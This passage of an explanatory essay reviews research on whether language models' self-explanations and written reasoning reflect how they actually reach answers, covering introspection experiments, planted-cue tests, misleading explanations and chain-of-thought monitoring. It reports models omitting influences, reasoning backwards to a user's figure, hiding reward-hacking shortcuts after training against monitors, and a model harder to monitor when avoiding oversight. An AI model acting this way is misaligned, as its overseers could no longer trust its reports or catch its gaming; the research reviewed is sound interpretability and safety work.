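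They made 32 pairs of models, with one model in each pair starting from the version of Qwen3-32B trained for 1,000 steps and the other from the version trained for 3,000. Both then learned one new character's preferences from the same examples, through training that changed only a small set of added parameters. All 64 models chose well, but only those that started from the later version reported the preferences accurately.

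For each model, the researchers gradually switched on the added parameters and estimated how much each part contributed to the choices, then did the same for the reports. This gave two lists of numbers, a for choices and b for reports, which they compared by

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a network has three parts, which contribute 3, 1 and 0 to its choices. If the parts contribute 3, 0 and 1 to its reports, the similarity is 9 ÷ 10 = .9. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is 1 ÷ 10 = .1.

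The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the others, a difference of .26 (confidence interval .16 to .36). In the accurate reporters, reports and choices both depended most on parts around layer 38. In the others, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49, whose output comes too late to affect layer 38.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the parts directly. They switched on only the parts that had mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the *other* task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to restore the same share. This is good evidence that the accurate reporters' choices and reports drew on the same stored information.

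The test cannot yet show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. The accurate reporters' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of .26, so a model one standard deviation below their average would have scored .08, the average for inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but not grounded.

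In addition, all the accurate reporters started from one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the test may have picked up some other difference between the two versions. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version, which reported some characters' weights more accurately than others'. Similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated, at .20 (.01 to .38).

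Even a reliable test of this kind would show only that choices and reports come from the same store of preferences, not that a report describes what happened in a particular choice. A police officer, for example, may know that he generally looks for bulges in clothing without knowing whether a bulge made him stop a particular man.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

If reports are grounded, they should change when behaviour does. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain their answers, then checked whether the explanations still matched the answers after the training had changed them.

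Researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The equivalent question for a shopper would be which stockings she would have chosen if the pairs had been in a different order.

The training also changed some of the model's answers, so the explanations it was learning went out of date. Guo and colleagues looked at the cases where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations. They did the same for moral verdicts on stories from the internet forum Reddit, where the model might be kinder if the story was in the first person, and for decisions to refuse a request, which might depend on the role the user claimed. When the model's explanation fitted either the old or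 the new behaviour, it fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral verdicts and 63 per cent for refusals, even though the training examples described the old behaviour. The researchers call this introspective coupling.

They also ruled out the possibility that the model's new behaviour was just easier to explain. They trained a second copy of the original model to explain the first one's new behaviour. On the questions with hints, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the first model explaining itself. This comparison is fairer than one between Llama and GPT-4o, because both copies started out identical.

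The coupling appeared only when the researchers also trained the model to keep answering roughly as it had before. Without that extra training, its behaviour changed much more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Further experiments suggested that the explanations in the training data must agree with the model's current behaviour at least 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They can come from a different model. After training on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, Qwen still explained its own behaviour best, though less accurately than before. The researchers found some evidence against their account when they varied the speed of training, so they do not yet know all the conditions for the coupling.

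They also tested the cause more directly, by copying internal activity from one question into another. Changes that shifted the model's answers tended to shift its explanations in the same direction (a correlation of .89, compared with .53 for the model trained without restraint). This is stronger evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, but the model may still have produced its explanations by working out what it would answer without the hint.

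A true report of what the answer would have been without a hint might be good enough for an audit of whether the hint influenced it. But the auditor must already suspect the hint and ask about it. Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single kind of influence and did not test whether it could report others.

### Beyond invented shoppers

The preferences in the experiments by Plunkett and by Atkinson were also unusually easy to report, because each consisted of five numerical weights and the questions named all five attributes. As in the study of homes, a model could report these weights accurately and still be influenced by something nobody had listed.

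Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe Plunkett's study as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they point out that fine-tuning may have stored facts about each character's preferences, which the model then looked up when asked. They also note that an outsider who watched enough of the model's choices could estimate the weights without asking, as the researchers did. Reports would be most useful when choices are rare or hard to observe, which is also when reports are hardest to check.

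The models were small or old by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Guo and colleagues' main model had about a quarter as many parameters as the one that learned to report in Atkinson's experiment. Because the ability to report depended so much on size, current models may do considerably better. But these results aren't enough to conclude that they do, particularly since some medium-sized models did worse than small ones.

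*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examined preferences that nobody had deliberately taught GPT-5-mini, a somewhat newer OpenAI model. The researchers used the model's choices between drugs to estimate which of four attributes mattered most to it, and compared this with the attribute it named. They then removed the information about each attribute or made the options equal on it. When the estimate and the model's answer disagreed, the attribute inferred from the choices more often had the larger effect. The model could report its preferences only in part, and an auditor who had seen enough of its choices would have done better to rely on them than on its answer.

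## Language models' written reasoning as a check on their answers

An auditor who has seen many of a model's choices can estimate what drives them. Often, though, the auditor has only one answer and the reasons the model gave for it. These may be reasoning written before the answer or an explanation given afterwards. Neither necessarily records how the model reached its answer, because both are text that the model has learned to produce.

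### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test such reasons by giving a model the same question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint added. If the answer changes, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else was different. They then check whether the model's reasons for its second answer mention the hint. Norman Maier's experiment with the swinging cord was similar, but he could not have the same person solve the puzzle twice.

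*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". If the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model switches to "to take credit", a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

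A faithful explanation should also leave out a word that made no difference. If researchers looked only at cases where the hint changed the answer, a model that mentioned every hint would get full marks. Cheah and colleagues therefore look at all the cases and correlate two things: whether the hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose that an inserted word changes 50 answers out of 100, and that the explanation mentions it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is then

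(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that always mentioned the word, or never did, would score 0.

Turpin and colleagues ran tests with planted cues in 2023 and found that models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. In 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering and found that their written reasoning did not always mention these influences either.

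Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a recent version of the test with 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The cue was a sentence before the question saying that an expert had concluded that a certain option was correct, and that option was always wrong. Three small models chose it about 22 per cent of the time without the cue, and the cue raised this by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8 per cent of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

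The model's failure to mention the expert's opinion is stranger than the shoppers' failure to mention the position of the stockings. An expert's opinion is a respectable reason for an answer, and the sentence about the expert was still in the text the model was working from when it explained itself.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to tests of this kind because a model may change its answer when someone removes a comma, so a changed answer might reflect the model's general instability rather than the content of the hint. The objection is reasonable for tests that insert single words, but general instability can't explain why the expert cue moved about two-thirds of the answers to the one option it named.

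The test is also less informative for stronger models, because such cues seldom mislead them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. If a cue does not change a model's answer, the model is right not to mention it, and researchers do not learn whether it would disclose an influence that did change its answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

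Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the total, with activity representing a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to activity representing a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together the two routes led to 95.

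The researchers confirmed the second route with a different problem. The same last-digit pattern was active when the model worked out the year, 1995, to complete a reference to volume 36 of a journal. When they replaced the pattern for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the researchers found the same two routes as before. Their method shows only part of what happens inside a model, so they could have missed something. Still, the model had most likely described how people add.

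They suggest that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition by different processes. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, so its explanation need not match how it adds. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their choices with theories learned from their culture.

The model gave that explanation after its answer, but reasoning written before an answer can also be misleading. In another test, the same model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to make the answer 4. Tracing its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's figure. When the researchers changed that figure, the written steps led to the new one. By contrast, when the model needed the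 square root of 0.64, it did calculate the square root of 64, and the user's suggestions did not change the result.

An auditor who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a faithful explanation. Anyone can follow the schoolbook method to confirm that 36 and 59 make 95, or use a calculator to find that the cosine is about 0.76, not 0.8. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using models' explanations this way, as arguments for people to weigh. For example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor.

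They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong, since the sum is correct however the model reached it, but the warning is sensible for a reader who cannot check the steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

### What an omission leaves open

If a cue changes a model's answer and the explanation does not mention it, the model may have constructed a plausible explanation from the answer alone, without using the cue. Or the cue may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh argues that the text could look the same in both cases, so reading more explanations cannot show which is true. Better questions or further training might bring out the cue if it already influences the explanation, but would be less likely to if it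 does not.

Eftekharizadeh therefore used three common methods to look inside the models. The first finds a few parts of the network that account for most of an effect. The second copies internal activity from the stage when the model answers to the stage when it explains, to see whether the explanation changes. The third looks for a direction in the internal activity that indicates which option the cue named, then changes the activity along that direction.

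All three methods can give impressive results for the wrong reason. In the most promising case, a direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and changing it affected the explaining stage more than changing a comparable random direction did. But Eftekharizadeh also repeated the procedure with scrambled cue labels. The resulting direction should have carried no information about the cue, yet changing it produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original direction's effect. Someone who had compared the original direction only with a random one would have concluded that the explanation drew on the cue.

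In the three models Eftekharizadeh mainly studied, none of the methods gave good evidence that the explanations used the cue once compared with a suitable control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the changes made to its activity were larger in one condition than in the other. The explanations might still have used the cue in some way that these methods could not detect. The results show how hard it is to establish that a report is grounded, even for researchers who can examine and alter the model.

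### Explanations that help predict other answers

Mayne and colleagues asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer who reads this should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has led the observer to a wrong prediction.

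The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Each question had two possible answers. Outside the moral dilemmas, the second question in each pair described a real case that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw the first question and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second question both with and without its explanation.

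The researchers called their measure normalised simulatability gain. If A is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and B is the share with it, the gain is

(B − A) ÷ (1 − A)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they made the observers' predictions less accurate overall.

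Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, which correspond to rises in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the observers received the models' written reasoning instead of explanations meant for users.

A sensible explanation might help even if it came from someone else, because it reminds the observer what usually matters in heart disease. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three best models in each family:

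| Model family | Model's own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals all exclude zero. The advantage held even when the other model was stronger. Most of these models reason in writing before they answer, and being able to consult that reasoning might explain the advantage. But the Gemma models do not reason in writing first, and their own explanations still helped slightly more.

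Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations had a real but small advantage, since the substitute explanations helped 88 to 95 per cent as much. This advantage does not show that a model observed how it reached a particular answer. It may come from a model knowing its usual preferences, as the people choosing homes may have, because the other models may have weighed age or blood pressure differently even though they gave the same answer.

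Knowing a model's general tendencies is still useful for many audits. A hospital that wants to know whether a model relies too heavily on age could learn something from the model's explanations, then test it on patients who differ only in age.

### Explanations that mislead

The same study found that some explanations made observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6 to 9 per cent for the larger commercial models.

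In one example, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

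An auditor who read only the first explanation would have had little reason to object, because the principle is respectable and supports the choice. Only after a second question did it become clear that the choice had not depended on that principle and had probably depended on the victims' sex.

However, misleading explanations did not usually seem to hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more misleading about race, sex or age than about other things. They were more misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the information most relevant to the task.

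Some of the failures may also occur because models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and no explanation can make such answers fully predictable. But this inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent for one Qwen model, which achieved 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for one Gemma model, which achieved 34.9 per cent.

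The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, where people might particularly want to know a model's reasons. The measure is also an average over ordinary cases in which a model has no obvious incentive to misreport. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

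### Ratings that changed with the wording

A model may also report on its own state, for instance that it is confident or stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested how much such reports depend on the words around them. Four models had to submit data to a checking program that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. At each step, they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

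In some runs, the models could use a tool described as resetting their internal state when they noticed "processing strain". The tool did not affect the task, which remained impossible. Yet after a model used it, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39). In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (a rating of 3). A tool that only reported the system's status produced smaller falls, and none for Claude.

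The tool's description seems to have caused most of the change, since the ratings fell about as much when the tool had the same soothing description but returned a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect remained even when the instructions said that such language meant nothing and that ratings should reflect only progress on the task.

The tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. But that would not explain why ratings were also lower over whole sessions when the tool was available.

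Szeider allows that the ratings might have been faithful. The description could have changed some internal state that the ratings then reflected accurately, just as a patient may really feel better after taking a sugar pill. Either way, the ratings improved while performance on the task did not, so they were poor evidence of progress for someone monitoring it.

This result is consistent with Mayne and colleagues', because a rating of strain is not a reason for an answer. It is more like the worry score that nurses gave at the Mayo Clinic. That score would be a much less reliable guide if it also depended on how someone had described the equipment.

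### Training pressure on what a model writes

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that rewarded or penalised a model partly for what it wrote in its reasoning. Google looked at how this affected what the model wrote about taking shortcuts, or "reward hacks", which earn a good score on a training task without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests without solving the intended problem.

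During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. An observer who counted only the words would have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

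If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common:

1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Shortcuts that the model did mention became only about 10 per cent less common, so counting words would have greatly exaggerated even that decline.

The change also makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 per cent of its solutions and never mentions one it has not taken. If its reasoning omits 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts, a solution whose reasoning mentions none has a 2.7 per cent chance of containing one. If it omits 36.4 per cent, the chance is 8.3 per cent.

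In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, although the runs were small and the effect could differ in size or speed in larger ones. Pressure on what a model writes can evidently change the writing more than the behaviour, much as officers learned from New York's stop forms which reasons to give.

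Google tries to avoid this. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it avoids "training directly against our monitors", the programs that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A company that follows this policy gives up one way of correcting a model to keep a source of information about it.

Training can also reward disclosure. Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their answer. The models became fairly accurate, reaching a correlation of .66 or slightly more, but they still had trouble mentioning the same phrases when they explained their answers. So if a model's explanation leaves out an influence, that is weak evidence that the model could not have reported it.

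The researchers then rewarded the models directly for mentioning a phrase if it had changed their answer and leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between whether a phrase influenced an answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as .664, and reached .691 on types of question that the models had not seen in training. Because the reward also counted against unnecessary mentions, the models could not earn it by mentioning every phrase. But models trained on one kind of inserted phrase became little or no better at disclosing another kind, such as a user's stated opinion. The method is therefore much more promising for influences that researchers already know about than for those they have not thought of.

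A related method teaches models to acknowledge shortcuts in their reasoning. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, July '25*, the method reduced the share of undetected shortcuts from 88 to 6 per cent. As with Cheah's models, someone first had to decide what the model should acknowledge.

### Reasoning that is never written down

Written reasoning is most useful to an auditor when the model needs it to get the answer. The same digest reports that monitoring it remains effective for tasks that require several real steps of reasoning. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text must contain at least some of the reasoning that led to the answer. It may still leave out why the model used one approach rather than another.

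In July 2025 about forty researchers from leading AI companies and other organisations described the chance to monitor models' reasoning as new and fragile. According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to measure how well people could monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Their concern about fragility was reasonable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. TNW reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model was trying to avoid oversight.

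A model that answers without writing out its reasoning can still explain its answer when asked, and the explanation may help to predict its other answers. But the explanation need not contain any of the work that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing anything down. It then described carrying the 1, and nothing in that description showed that it had used another method.
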